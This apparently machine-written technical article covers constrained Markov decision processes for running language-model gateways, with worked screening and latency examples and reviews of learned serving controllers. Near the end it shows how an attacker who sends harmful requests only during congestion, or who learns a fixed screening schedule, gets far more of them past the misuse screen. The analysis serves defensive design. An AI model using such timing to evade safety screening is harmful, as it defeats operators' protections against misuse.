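# Constrained Markov decision processes for running AI services against adversaries

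## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does it control in an AI service?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes the situation and picks an action, which affects both how the step scores on two or more measures and what situation comes next. The aim is to get the best total on one measure while keeping the totals on the others within limits. Without the limits, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Operations researchers developed MDPs in the 1950s, and MDPs now underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have used CMDPs to control queues, networks and robots, and more recently services built on large language models.

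Checking every request to an AI service thoroughly for misuse takes time, which makes answers late under heavy load. Sending every question to the largest model may improve the answers, but it also fills the queue. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) turns such trade-offs into a problem that a computer can solve, such as minimising late answers while letting through no more than a stated number of harmful requests. The *controller* is the component that sets the service's actions at run time. Most of the theory assumes that load, faults and harmful requests follow fixed probabilities. Attackers can break this assumption by watching the controller and responding to it.

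### A gateway in front of a language model

Picture a company that offers a language model over the internet, with a gateway between the users and the model. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines an application gateway as the model engine together with request handling, authentication, rate limiting, input validation, output filtering and safety mechanisms. (The document is one researcher's Internet-Draft, a work in progress that expired in July 2026, so its vocabulary is a proposal and not a standard.)

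The *state* is the information the controller has when it acts, such as how many requests are waiting, how full the servers' memory is, and how suspicious the current request looks. It must include everything from the past that affects the future, which is what "Markov" means here. If a request has a deadline, for example, the state must include the time already elapsed. In *INFRAMIND*, Kabir, Zheng and Lou (2026) built a controller of this kind for teams of language models that work on a question together. Before each model call, the controller receives a numerical summary of the question and of the role to fill, the time remaining, and each model's queue length, recent latency and memory use.

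An *action* is anything the controller can set at run time. In an AI service it can:

- admit a request, hold it in a queue or turn it away;
- choose which model answers, and how long the model may reason;
- decide which waiting request goes next;
- screen inputs and outputs lightly or strictly;
- start or release servers;
- refuse to answer, or cut an answer off partway.

Real controllers handle a few of these at a time. Kabir and colleagues' controller picks a model and a reasoning style together for each call, so five models and three styles give it fifteen possible actions. The controller in *Optimal Flow Admission Control in Edge Computing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fox, De Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) has only two actions, accepting or rejecting video and other data streams that arrive at small servers near the network's edge.

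*Transitions* are the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. If the controller admits a long request, for example, the next state will probably have a longer queue. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. *Costs* are numbers assigned to a state and an action, such as 1 for each late answer and 0 otherwise. The cost of refusing requests is easy to forget. Unless refusals count against the objective or have their own limit, the optimal policy is to refuse every request, because a gateway that does so is never late and never helps a criminal.

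A modeller could also use smaller steps. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) treat the text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and harmful language as the cost to keep within a budget. A gateway controller takes in a whole request at each step, which captures less detail about content, but queues and congestion appear only at this level.

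### What counts as late

A language model delivers its answer token by token, so an answer can be late in several ways. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) lists the conventional measures, and Gaikwad defines most of them the same way. *Time to first token* (TTFT) runs from the request to the first token of the answer, including time in the queue. *Time between tokens* is the gap between one token and the next. *Time per output token* (TPOT) is the average of those gaps within one answer, calculated as the total time minus TTFT, divided by one less than the number of tokens. *End-to-end latency* runs from the request to the last token. For comparison, *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* puts typical reading speed at about six tokens per second.

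The choice between these measures matters because TPOT is an average, so it can look fine despite a long pause. Suppose an answer has 101 tokens, and 99 of the gaps between them last 10 milliseconds while one lasts four seconds. Its TPOT is only about 50 milliseconds, although the reader sat through a four-second freeze. When a test limits both measures, *ECO* (2026), which tunes the configuration of serving systems, checks the 90th percentile of TPOT across requests and, separately, the 90th percentile of all the individual gaps pooled together. Even the pooled check would miss this freeze if it were the only one, since it is one gap in a hundred.

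*PolyServe* (2025) instead gives each token a deadline. Token number $i$ is due by TTFT + $i$ · TPOT, where TTFT and TPOT are the target values. With targets of 2 seconds and 80 milliseconds, a four-second freeze right after an on-time first token makes the second token miss its deadline of 2.16 seconds. The same freeze near the end of the answer causes no missed deadlines, because the earlier tokens came well ahead of schedule, and the service could have held some back to give the reader a steady stream.

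Latency over thousands of requests can be summarised by an average or by a tail value, which is a chosen percentile. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) defines both for each type of latency. Gaikwad warns that a mean hides the shape of the distribution, and recommends at least 1,000 samples for an accurate 99th percentile. A *service-level objective* (SLO) is a stated target for such a measure, for example 95% of answers within two seconds. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf benchmarks, sets its targets at the 99th percentile. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B in interactive use, these are a TTFT of at most 2 seconds and a TPOT of at most 15 milliseconds. For another model, DeepSeek-R1, the benchmark specifies Poisson arrivals, which means that requests come at random moments, independently of one another and of the system's performance.

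A CMDP can constrain a mean directly, because a mean is a total divided by a count. It can also constrain a percentile target. "95% of answers within two seconds" is the same as "at most 5% of answers late", so the constraint adds 0.95 for each late answer, subtracts 0.05 for each punctual one, and requires the expected sum to be no more than zero. This limits expected late answers to 5% of expected answers, even when the controller's admission decisions change how many answers there are.

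### The definition, and an example

Formally, a CMDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a cost $c_0$ for the objective, further costs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ with limits $d_1,\dots,d_K$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. Every policy $\pi$ then has $K+1$ expected totals,

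$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad i=0,1,\dots,K,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. The task is to

$$\text{minimise } V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K.$$

Many authors, including Chen and colleagues, maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost, which only changes the sign of the objective. Others use the total over a fixed number of steps, or a long-run average, instead of a discounted sum.

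In an invented example, a gateway receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Ten per cent of time slots are congested, independently of whether requests are harmful. The controller can screen fully, which lets through 1% of harmful requests, or lightly, which lets through 20%. In congested slots, full screening makes 50% of answers late and light screening makes 5% late. In normal slots, no answers are late with either. The operator wants to minimize late answers while letting through at most 2 harmful requests on average.

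Full screening has no downside in normal slots, so the controller only has to decide how often to use it in congested ones. About 90 harmful requests arrive in normal slots, and an average of 0.9 requests pass. About 10 arrive in congested slots. If the controller fully screens a fraction $f$ of congested cases, then $2-1.9f$ of those 10 pass, and the total is $2.9-1.9f$. Setting this equal to 2 gives $f=9/19$, or about 47%.

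| Screening policy | Harmful requests that pass (expected) | Late answers, share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Light everywhere | 20 | 0.5% |
| Full in normal slots, light in congested | 2.9 | 0.5% |
| Full in normal slots, full in 9/19 of congested cases | 2.0 | 2.6% |
| Full everywhere | 1.0 | 5.0% |

Under the optimal policy, 26.3% of answers in congested slots are late, or 263 of the 1,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that screening does not change the chance of later congestion. In a real gateway, slow screening lengthens the queue, so the controller has to plan ahead.

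### The linear program

Planning ahead looks hard, because the totals depend on a policy in a tangled way: changing what the controller does in one state changes how often it visits all the others. The standard way out is to stop describing a policy by its rule and to describe it by its *occupancy measure*, that is, how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

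In these variables every total is a plain weighted sum, since $(1-\gamma)V_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)$. Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, though. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the start or from a transition out of another state:

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

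The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that any nonnegative table that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear program that minimises a linear function of $\nu$ subject to the balance equations and the $K$ limits, which are also linear. The solution gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. For a process with a fixed number of steps, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same construction with a separate table for each step.

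In the gateway example, the table has four entries, each a share of all requests. At the optimum, they are 0.900 for normal and full, 0 for normal and light, 0.047 for congested and full, and 0.053 for congested and light. The balance equations only require the two normal entries to add up to 0.9 and the two congested entries to add up to 0.1.

The program can become too large to write down, because it has one unknown for every pair of state and action, and the number of states grows quickly. In the admission problem of Fox and colleagues, it grows at least as fast as $M^{\psi+2}$, where $M$ is the number of traffic classes and $\psi$ is the number of streams that the largest server can hold. With four classes and room for twenty streams, that expression is about 18 trillion. Fox and colleagues, like Kabir and colleagues, therefore learn a policy from experience.

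### Limits have prices

Most learning methods rest on a second way of looking at the problem. Instead of forbidding a policy to exceed a limit, charge it for doing so. With one limit, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(V_1(\pi)-d_1\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of the limited quantity, in units of the objective. For a fixed price this is an ordinary MDP with a single cost, $c_0+\lambda c_1$, and ordinary methods solve it. The remaining job is to find the right price. Kabir and colleagues do this by feedback: after each batch of questions the price of time goes up if the workflows used more than their time budgets on average, and down if they used less.

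In the gateway example, the price is the number of late answers avoided for each additional harmful request that gets through. Moving one congested request from full to light screening avoids 0.45 late answers. It also adds 0.0019 expected harmful passes, because one request in a hundred is harmful and light screening misses 19 percentage points more of those than full screening does. The price is therefore about 237 late answers per harmful request, or 2.4 percentage points of lateness across the 10,000 requests. If the operator finds that rate unreasonably high or low, the limit of 2 is in the wrong place.

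Small increases in the limit save 2.4 points per request, but only until the limit reaches 2.9. Every congested slot then already has light screening, so allowing more harm through saves nothing further. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 therefore saves 2.1 points rather than 2.4.

The pricing approach gives the same answer as the original problem if some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is the usual sufficient condition, called *Slater's condition*. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) states it for the occupancy program and uses it to recast the constrained problem as a zero-sum game with the same optimal value, in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the prices. The condition holds in the example because full screening everywhere lets 1 harmful request pass, below the limit of 2.

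Strictly speaking, a finite problem with known numbers does not need it. *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) points out in a footnote that finite linear programs have this equality (strong duality) without any Slater-type condition. What the spare room does provide is a ceiling on the price. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the limit by a margin $\rho$. At the optimal price $\lambda^*$ no policy has a lower Lagrangian than the optimum $V_0^*$, so $V_0^*\le V_0(\bar\pi)-\lambda^*\rho$, and hence

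$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_0(\bar\pi)-V_0^*}{\rho}.$$

For the gateway, full screening meets the limit with a margin of 1 and produces 500 late answers, compared with 263 under the optimal policy. The Lagrange multiplier therefore cannot exceed (500 − 263)/1 = 237, and it equals 237. If the operator tightened the limit to 1, the margin would be zero and every multiplier from 237 upward would be optimal. A learning rule that raises the multiplier after every overshoot would then have no natural stopping point. With a limit below 1, no policy complies, and the multiplier would increase without bound.

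### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in a CMDP the optimal policy may have to be randomised. The gateway's best deterministic policy within the limit is full screening in every slot, which makes 5% of answers late, compared with 2.6% under the randomised policy. Light screening in every congested slot would break the limit, and a policy that depends only on whether the slot is congested can reach a middle level only by choosing randomly between light and full screening.

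The 9/19 in the mixture comes from the limit, because the multiplier alone does not determine the mixture either. At a multiplier of 237 late answers per harmful request, full screening everywhere has a Lagrangian of 500 − 237 = 263, and light screening in congested slots has 50 + 0.9 × 237 = 263, so the two tie with each other and with every mixture of them. With a slightly higher multiplier the controller would always screen fully, and with a slightly lower one it would always screen lightly in congested slots. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the idea that the right multiplier alone solves the problem "seriously flawed" because the policies that minimise the Lagrangian at that multiplier include some that break the limit as well as the true optimum. A training method that adjusts the multiplier and then keeps its last policy may therefore end up with one that breaks the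 limit.

The same essay gives a two-state example in which the right amount of randomness depends on where the process starts. Moving right from the left state earns 1 on the objective but −1 on a second reward, whose total must not fall below zero. The right state earns 1 on both. Only the immediate reward counts. If the process starts on the left with probability 3/4, the best policy stays there two times in three and earns 0.5, while the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint earns 0.25. If the process starts on the left with probability 1/2 or less, always moving right satisfies the constraint. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy is best from every starting state.

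A little randomness is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved in 1989 that, for long-run averages, a controller with $K$ limits needs to randomise in at most $K$ states. Fox and colleagues reach a matching result for admission control, where the controller needs to randomise in at most one state for each server's bandwidth limit, and in none when no limit binds. The gateway has one limit and randomises only in the congested state.

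Operators may still dislike randomized rules, because choosing at random how closely the gateway checks a customer is hard to explain to that customer and hard to reproduce after an incident. Deterministic rules have a different drawback. Checking whether any such rule meets the limits is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large problem. For problems with a single limit, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that a round-robin policy, which alternates on a fixed schedule, does as well as a randomized one over the long run. The gateway could screen fully in nine of every nineteen congested slots. This schedule loses nothing against random traffic, but anyone who works it out knows when to send a bad request.

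### Totals, probabilities and single steps

These limits apply to an *expected total*, but an operator who writes "at most 2 harmful requests may pass" may have meant something stronger. Under the optimal policy, each of the 100 harmful requests has a 2% chance of passing, so the expected total is 2 and the policy meets its limit exactly. If the outcomes are independent, however, more than 2 requests will pass in about 32% of runs, and 5 or more will pass in about 5%.

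A limit on a *probability* addresses that complaint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways of writing a safety limit. One of them, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability that the process ever enters an unsafe state. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train walking robots and drones under such limits. They stress that limits on probabilities and on expected totals are not equivalent, although a suitably chosen cost can make a limit on the total imply one on the probability. This is possible because the chance of at least one bad event is never more than the expected number of bad events. If the expected number is at most 0.05, for example, the chance of any bad event is at most 5%.

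That approach is safe but can be very wasteful, and it is sometimes impossible. The gateway can't use it, because even full screening everywhere lets through 1 harmful request per run on average, and at least one gets through in about 63% of runs. Suppose the operator instead accepts at most a 5% chance that more than 2 get through. Full screening everywhere still leaves about an 8% chance, so no policy can meet this limit unless the operator improves the screen itself.

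The strictest constraints apply at every step. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a version in which the expected cost at each step must stay within a threshold from one in which the actual cost must stay within it with probability one. The probability-one version suits quantities that the controller sets itself. In Fox and colleagues' model, a full server has no "accept" action, so the limit on simultaneous streams holds in every run without a penalty to enforce it. The probability-one version does not suit a screen that misses one harmful request in a hundred, because only a policy that refuses everyone could then guarantee that no harmful request passes.

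Latency has the same split between the average and individual requests. Kabir and colleagues train their controller to keep the expected ratio of time used to time allowed at or below 1, but they judge it by how many requests meet their deadlines. If half the requests took a fifth of their allowed time and the other half took 1.8 times theirs, the average ratio would be 1, but half the requests would miss their deadlines.

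Stricter forms of constraint can also preserve Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds in ordinary MDPs: from any state the process reaches, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that, in processes that may settle into separate groups of states, a limit on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. A limit on what happens along each run avoids the problem. This is probably because an expected limit lets some runs exceed it if others compensate, but when the rest of the plan is judged from within one of those runs, the others no longer count.

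Low pass rates in some slots can likewise offset high ones in others. Under the optimal gateway policy, a harmful request has a 1% chance of passing in a normal slot and an 11% chance in a congested one. Of the 2 passes expected per 100 harmful requests, 1.1 come from the tenth of slots that are congested. Requiring at most 2% in congested slots as well would mean full screening in 18 of every 19 congested cases, and would raise the share of all answers that are late from 2.6% to 4.8%. The optimal policy stays within its limit only if no more than a tenth of harmful requests arrive in congested slots, and the controller does nothing to ensure this.

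## How well do these controllers work when load and failures are random?

The gateway in the example stays within its limit because congestion and harmful requests follow fixed, independent probabilities. Researchers have built working controllers on similar assumptions, and these clearly outperform serving systems that don't adjust to server load. It is much less certain that they outperform a simple rule based on load.

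### INFRAMIND: a controller for teams of language models

INFRAMIND, the controller that Kabir and colleagues built, works at two levels. When a question arrives, a *planner* chooses how many model calls will work on it, their roles, and how results pass between them. That plan stays fixed. Before each call, an *executor* chooses the model and one of three prompts: one for just the answer, one for two or three steps of reasoning, and one for full working with a check. The executor makes these choices call by call because queues change while the question is being processed. If the large model has become congested since the plan was made, the executor can choose an idle smaller model and use the time saved for deeper reasoning.

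Both levels read each model's load from vLLM, an open-source engine that runs the models. Each question has a time budget $\beta$, which is also its deadline. Every model processes waiting calls with the earliest deadline first, but never interrupts a running call.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be the time the whole workflow takes. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[Y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[L/\beta]\le 1,$$

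and in training a workflow scores $Y-\lambda L/\beta$, where $\lambda$ is the price of time. This price determines when a worse model is the better choice. For the last call in a workflow, a faster option is preferable if the seconds it saves exceed $\beta/\lambda$ times the loss in expected correctness. With a budget of 100 seconds and $\lambda=0.2$, the starting value in training, it is worth giving up 10 percentage points of correctness to save more than 50 seconds.

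Kabir and colleagues also calculate the value of seeing the load before choosing a model. Suppose the servers are quiet with probability $p$ and busy otherwise. The large model is better by $\delta_0$ when they are quiet, and the small model is better by $\delta_1$ when they are busy. On average, a controller that sees the load gains $\min\{p\,\delta_0,(1-p)\,\delta_1\}$ over the best one that does not. For example, if $p=0.8$, $\delta_0=0.2$ and $\delta_1=0.5$, always choosing the large model loses 0.10 on average and always choosing the small one loses 0.16, so seeing the load is worth 0.10. The calculation takes the probability of busy servers as given.

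The planner and executor learn through standard reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after it has scored well. Together they have only about 471,000 parameters, and training does not change the language models. Training covered arrival rates from 10 to 200 requests a minute and budgets from 10 to 300 seconds. The penalty weight for exceeding the time budget changes slowly. If workflows take twice their budgets on average, the weight rises by only 0.1 over 100 batches, and it cannot exceed 1. The policies are fixed after training, so the weight does not rise if answers start to run late.

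The main tests used five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two GPUs, with Poisson arrivals. None of the three comparison systems adjusts for load. MoA combines answers from the pool of models, GPTSwarm uses a learned pattern of cooperation that is the same for every question, and MasRouter picks a team to suit the question. When Kabir and colleagues increased the load twentyfold, no model's share of MasRouter's calls changed by more than 1.11 percentage points. At 200 requests a minute, the small models had an average of 133 requests running or waiting, and the larger ones had 8.

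The table shows the results at 100 requests a minute. The last column is INFRAMIND's mean latency divided by its budget, which was 100 seconds for the two programming benchmarks (MBPP and HumanEval) and 300 seconds for the others.

| Benchmark | INFRAMIND: correct within 300 s | Best comparison system: correct within 300 s | INFRAMIND: mean latency ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.0% | 33.4% | 0.97 |
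| MBPP | 76.0% | 21.3% | 1.67 |
| GSM-Hard | 56.4% | 11.8% | 0.27 |
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.8% | 8.6% | 1.24 |

INFRAMIND delivers far more useful answers on four of the five benchmarks, but on two of them it exceeds its limit, even though the limit applies only to the average. One reason may be that the same penalty weight is used for every arrival rate in training, so slack under light load makes up for overruns under heavy load. It may also be that no policy could meet the budget at this load. The GSM-Hard figures come from a version with a fixed penalty weight, which doesn't adjust to a limit. Kabir and colleagues say their analysis gives no deadline guarantee for the learned policy.

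Some of INFRAMIND's advantage in the table could come from queue order, since it served requests with the earliest deadlines first on three of the benchmarks, while the comparison systems served requests in order of arrival. A fairer test used deadline order for every system, with 500 MATH questions arriving at 50 a minute and deadlines from 10 to 300 seconds. INFRAMIND answered 33.8% correctly and on time, against 20.4% for MasRouter and 0.2% for each of the others. It met 49.6% of its deadlines if wrong answers are included.

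Kabir and colleagues replaced the executor's learned choices with random ones and kept the planner and the queue order. The random version still delivered 30.0%, and its mean latency was 102 seconds instead of 160. It kept 9.6 of the 13.4 points that separate INFRAMIND from MasRouter. Much of the benefit probably comes from spreading calls over all the models, which random choice also does. The learned choices add the other 3.8 points, or 19 answers in 500.

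Live load data made a clearer difference. On MMLU-Pro at 100 requests a minute, a version retrained without it delivered 21.8% instead of 28.0% and took about twice as long. Delaying the data by up to 10 seconds did no visible harm.

Most of these tests use the same kind of random arrivals, so Kabir and colleagues also replayed arrival times recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One recording resembles a Poisson process. The other is much burstier, with gaps between requests that vary about 13 times as much relative to their mean. With a 60-second deadline, INFRAMIND's share of requests answered on time fell from 44.8% in the Poisson-like replay to 34.6% in the bursty one, while MasRouter's fell from 39.6% to 18.6%. INFRAMIND's answers still took 132 seconds on average in the bursty replay, more than twice the deadline.

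In another replay of Azure timings, with 15 models and the same MATH questions, INFRAMIND answered 54.8% of them correctly and on time, compared with 11.6% for MasRouter. The two systems did not receive equal training in this comparison, and the significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

### Planning around known probabilities

INFRAMIND learns from experience, but a computer can work out the policy in advance if the probabilities are known. *Model Selection for Latency-Critical Inference Serving* (Mendoza, Romero and Trippel, 2024) did this for image and text classifiers with a system called RAMSIS. Earlier systems picked one model for each level of average load, but random arrivals come in bursts and lulls, and during a lull a server has time to run a slower, more accurate model.

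RAMSIS assumes Poisson arrivals and known running times. The state for each server is just the number of waiting requests and the time left until the earliest deadline. The action is the choice of model, which then processes the whole queue as one batch. This is an ordinary MDP and not a constrained one: the reward is the model's accuracy if the batch meets the earliest deadline, and zero if not. No limit appears in the problem, but the solution makes it possible to calculate the expected share of late answers,

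$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the chosen model misses the deadline in state } s],$$

and an operator who finds this too high can add servers. The calculation gives an average over all requests, so it promises nothing about any particular one.

In a test with Twitter load levels of 1,617 to 3,905 requests a second, RAMSIS missed 0.14% of deadlines on average. It matched the accuracy of the two comparison systems with about 19% fewer servers on average for images and 28% fewer for text. However, the Twitter data records only the number of requests in each interval, so Mendoza and colleagues drew the arrival times from a Poisson process, which the planner also assumes. The classifiers' running times were also unusually predictable, varying by only about 10 milliseconds. Language models are harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. In INFRAMIND's MATH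 test, the average call produced 670 tokens, but one call in twenty produced more than 2,000.

The edge admission controller of Fox and colleagues is a true CMDP, but its limit is on bandwidth, not latency. Data streams arrive by a Poisson process and stay for exponentially distributed times. Each server's expected discounted total bandwidth cost must stay within a limit, so bandwidth use can exceed the long-run rate in busy periods if quieter ones compensate. The learning method splits the problem into one small part per server-application pair. It earned about 15% more reward than a simple rule that accepts streams until a server reaches a fixed, well-tuned occupancy. A general-purpose deep learning method for CMDPs, which did not use this structure, only matched the simple rule and needed about twice as many training episodes.

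Even with a known kind of randomness, the learned policies sometimes violated their constraints. When Fox and colleagues compared different numbers of applications per server, they accepted a policy if it met at least half of its constraints and exceeded the rest by less than 5%. Their method also searches only deterministic policies, although the best policy may have to randomise in one state per server. This restriction hurt most when each server hosted few applications.

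In packet networks, a CMDP can minimise the cost of network resources while requiring the rate of packets that arrive by their deadlines to stay above a target. This constraint is closer to what users care about than a cap on average delay. Constrained deep reinforcement learning can find policies for this problem that deliver packets on time where methods designed for average delay fall short. Although each packet has its own deadline, the guarantee covers only a proportion of packets, much like an SLO of 95% within two seconds.

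### Do learned controllers beat simple rules?

The systems INFRAMIND was compared with all ignore load, so beating them doesn't show that a controller has to learn. Kabir and colleagues argue that sending each call to the shortest queue would not be enough, because such a rule can't judge whether a model can solve the task, but they didn't compare INFRAMIND with a rule of this kind. The best evidence on simple rules comes from *autoscaling*, where a controller adds or removes copies of a service as demand changes.

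*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares six deep reinforcement learning algorithms with the kind of rule used by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on many machines. To keep processors 70% busy, the rule multiplies the current number of copies of the service by the actual utilisation divided by 70%, then rounds up. The researchers ran the comparison in a simulator with six traffic patterns and trained each algorithm five times.

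The rule was the cheapest controller on all six traffic patterns, apart from algorithms that saved money by letting the service fail. It never broke the service limits on steady, periodic or slowly rising traffic. On bursty traffic it averaged 30.0 violations, against 13.7 for PPO, a common learning algorithm that INFRAMIND's executor also uses, but PPO cost 24% more. On a sudden spike the rule had 15.0 violations and the best learned controller had 18.9, although the paper's abstract claims that learning does better there. Some reported violation counts are larger than the number of steps in a run, so it is safer to use them to rank the controllers than to treat them as rates.

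It is also unclear whether PPO found a better trade-off for bursty traffic or just ran more spare capacity. A rule that aimed for 50% utilisation instead of 70% would also cost more and would probably break fewer limits, but Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rule only with a 70% target. The reward doesn't resolve this, because it applies a fixed penalty for each violation, equal to the cost of running one copy for 100 steps. With a CMDP, the operator would set the acceptable level of violations and then compare costs. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, and longer training might narrow the gap.

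Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-examined three influential learned controllers: DeepRM, which allocates computing resources; Decima, which schedules jobs made of dependent tasks; and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. None is a CMDP, since each optimises a single score. Before running the tests, the researchers recorded nine predictions, namely that each controller would do worse than a non-learning competitor under delayed measurements, under a workload with more extreme values, and under adversarially altered observations. Every test used 30 paired runs, and the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

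Seven of the nine predictions failed, but Khilji and colleagues do not take this as evidence in favour of learning, because most of the results had other explanations. The clearest example is Rossi's autoscaler. The table shows how much more its competitor cost, so a positive number favours the learned controller.

| Condition | Simple threshold rule supplied with the simulator | Production-like autoscaler |
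|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements delayed by 10 seconds | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Occasional very long service times | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Adversarially altered observations | −91.0 | −36.8 |

With delayed measurements, the threshold rule swung between too many copies and too few, and demand repeatedly reached about three times capacity. The production-like autoscaler avoids this by ignoring small deviations and waiting five minutes before it removes copies. Against this autoscaler, the learned controller's advantage fell from 965 cost units to 23, and it disappeared when the autoscaler aimed for 60% utilisation or more. With fresh measurements, the threshold rule had the lowest cost of the three. Rossi's controller also keeps learning while it runs. Under delay, a version that had stopped learning lost to the threshold rule by 234 units.

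DeepRM's advantage with delayed measurements came partly from how the test handled outdated actions, which left its competitor doing nothing in 68.6% of the steps. A different way of handling them cut the advantage by 63%. Decima beat even a stronger scheduler that the researchers added, but it lost to the original competitor at one smaller delay. Its published 21% improvement was measured on a live cluster. The released simulator can't reproduce that comparison, and the best available substitute gives an improvement of 3.0%.

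These findings do not show that CMDP controllers fail. Khilji and colleagues suggest CMDPs as one way to turn service contracts into limits, but they object to scores that hide trade-offs. Rossi's controller changed its configuration about 1,500 times per test window, against 56 times for the threshold rule, yet this barely affected its score because such changes had a weight of only 1%. Random failures also remain a gap in the evidence, which is mostly about load and measurements because, according to Khilji and colleagues, current benchmarks leave out broken components.

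### Altered observations

The adversarial test is the closest this evidence comes to an attacker. Khilji and colleagues made small changes to what each learned controller observed, chosen to disturb its decisions, while the competitor saw the true state. DeepRM's preferred action changed in 69.8% of states, and Rossi's controller acted differently in 20.9% of steps, but the overall results hardly changed. DeepRM's lead over its competitor, measured in job slowdown, fell from 24.5 to 23.6. The prediction failed for DeepRM and Decima but held for Rossi's controller, which was already losing without any attack.

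When a controller makes different decisions in most states but gets almost the same result, the controller may be robust, or the simulator may penalize bad decisions too little. Many actions may be about equally good, so that a wrong choice does little harm. To test this, the researchers retrained DeepRM with fewer jobs to choose from. Cutting the options from ten to three did not make the attack more harmful, and DeepRM failed to learn properly with only one, so the cause remains unknown. The simulators also leave out competition for shared hardware and the resulting delays, which could make bad decisions do more harm in a real service.

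The attack was also limited because it targeted individual decisions, whereas an attacker who wants to delay answers would look for the few decisions that do lasting damage to the queue. When the attack's changes were four times as large, DeepRM's simulation never finished.

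## What changes when the disturbance reacts to the controller?

Under random traffic, the gateway's best policy screens fully in normal slots and in 9/19 of congested ones. Suppose an attacker learns that screening loosens when the service is busy, and sends the same 100 harmful requests only in congested slots. Each request then has an 11% chance of passing, so 11 get through on average, although the limit is 2. The limit is exceeded because harmful requests now arrive only during congestion, while the two are independent in the linear program. The number of harmful requests, the frequency of congestion and the controller's policy have not changed.

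If a fraction $q$ of the harmful requests arrives in congested slots, the expected number that pass is

$$100\,\big[(1-q)\times 0.01+q\times 0.11\big]=1+10q.$$

Random arrivals give $q=0.1$ and exactly 2 passes, which is the limit, so any larger $q$ exceeds it. The attacker does not need accurate timing, because placing only half the requests in congested slots still gets 6 through.

To stay within the limit no matter when harmful requests arrive, the controller must screen fully in 18/19 of congested cases. This raises the share of congested answers that are late from 26.3% to 47.6%, which adds 213 late answers in 10,000. During an attack, one congested request in ten is harmful, and the extra screening stops 9 harmful requests, or one for about every 24 additional late answers. If nobody attacks and traffic is random, only one congested request in a hundred is harmful, so the same 213 late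 answers stop only 0.9 harmful requests, or one for every 237.

If a second limit allows at most 30% of answers in congested slots to be late, the controller can screen fully in at most 5/9 of congested cases, or about 56%. It needs at least 47% under random traffic, so a range of policies meets both limits, but it needs 95% against the attacker, so no policy does. Better learning or more computing power to search for a policy cannot change this. The operator must accept that about 9.4 harmful requests pass under attack, let more answers be late, buy servers or a better screen, or turn some requests away, which is an action the example leaves out.

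### What the attacker knows

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, give a definition that covers most kinds of opponent. They divide time into episodes, which for the gateway could be days, and the controller uses one policy $\pi_t$ in each. The opponent also has a policy, $\mu_t$, which is some function of everything the controller has done so far and is doing now:

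$$\mu_t=f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t).$$

Restrictions on $f_t$ then produce a scale of opponents.

- A *stochastic disturbance* ignores the controller and follows the same law in every episode. The problem is an ordinary MDP or CMDP.
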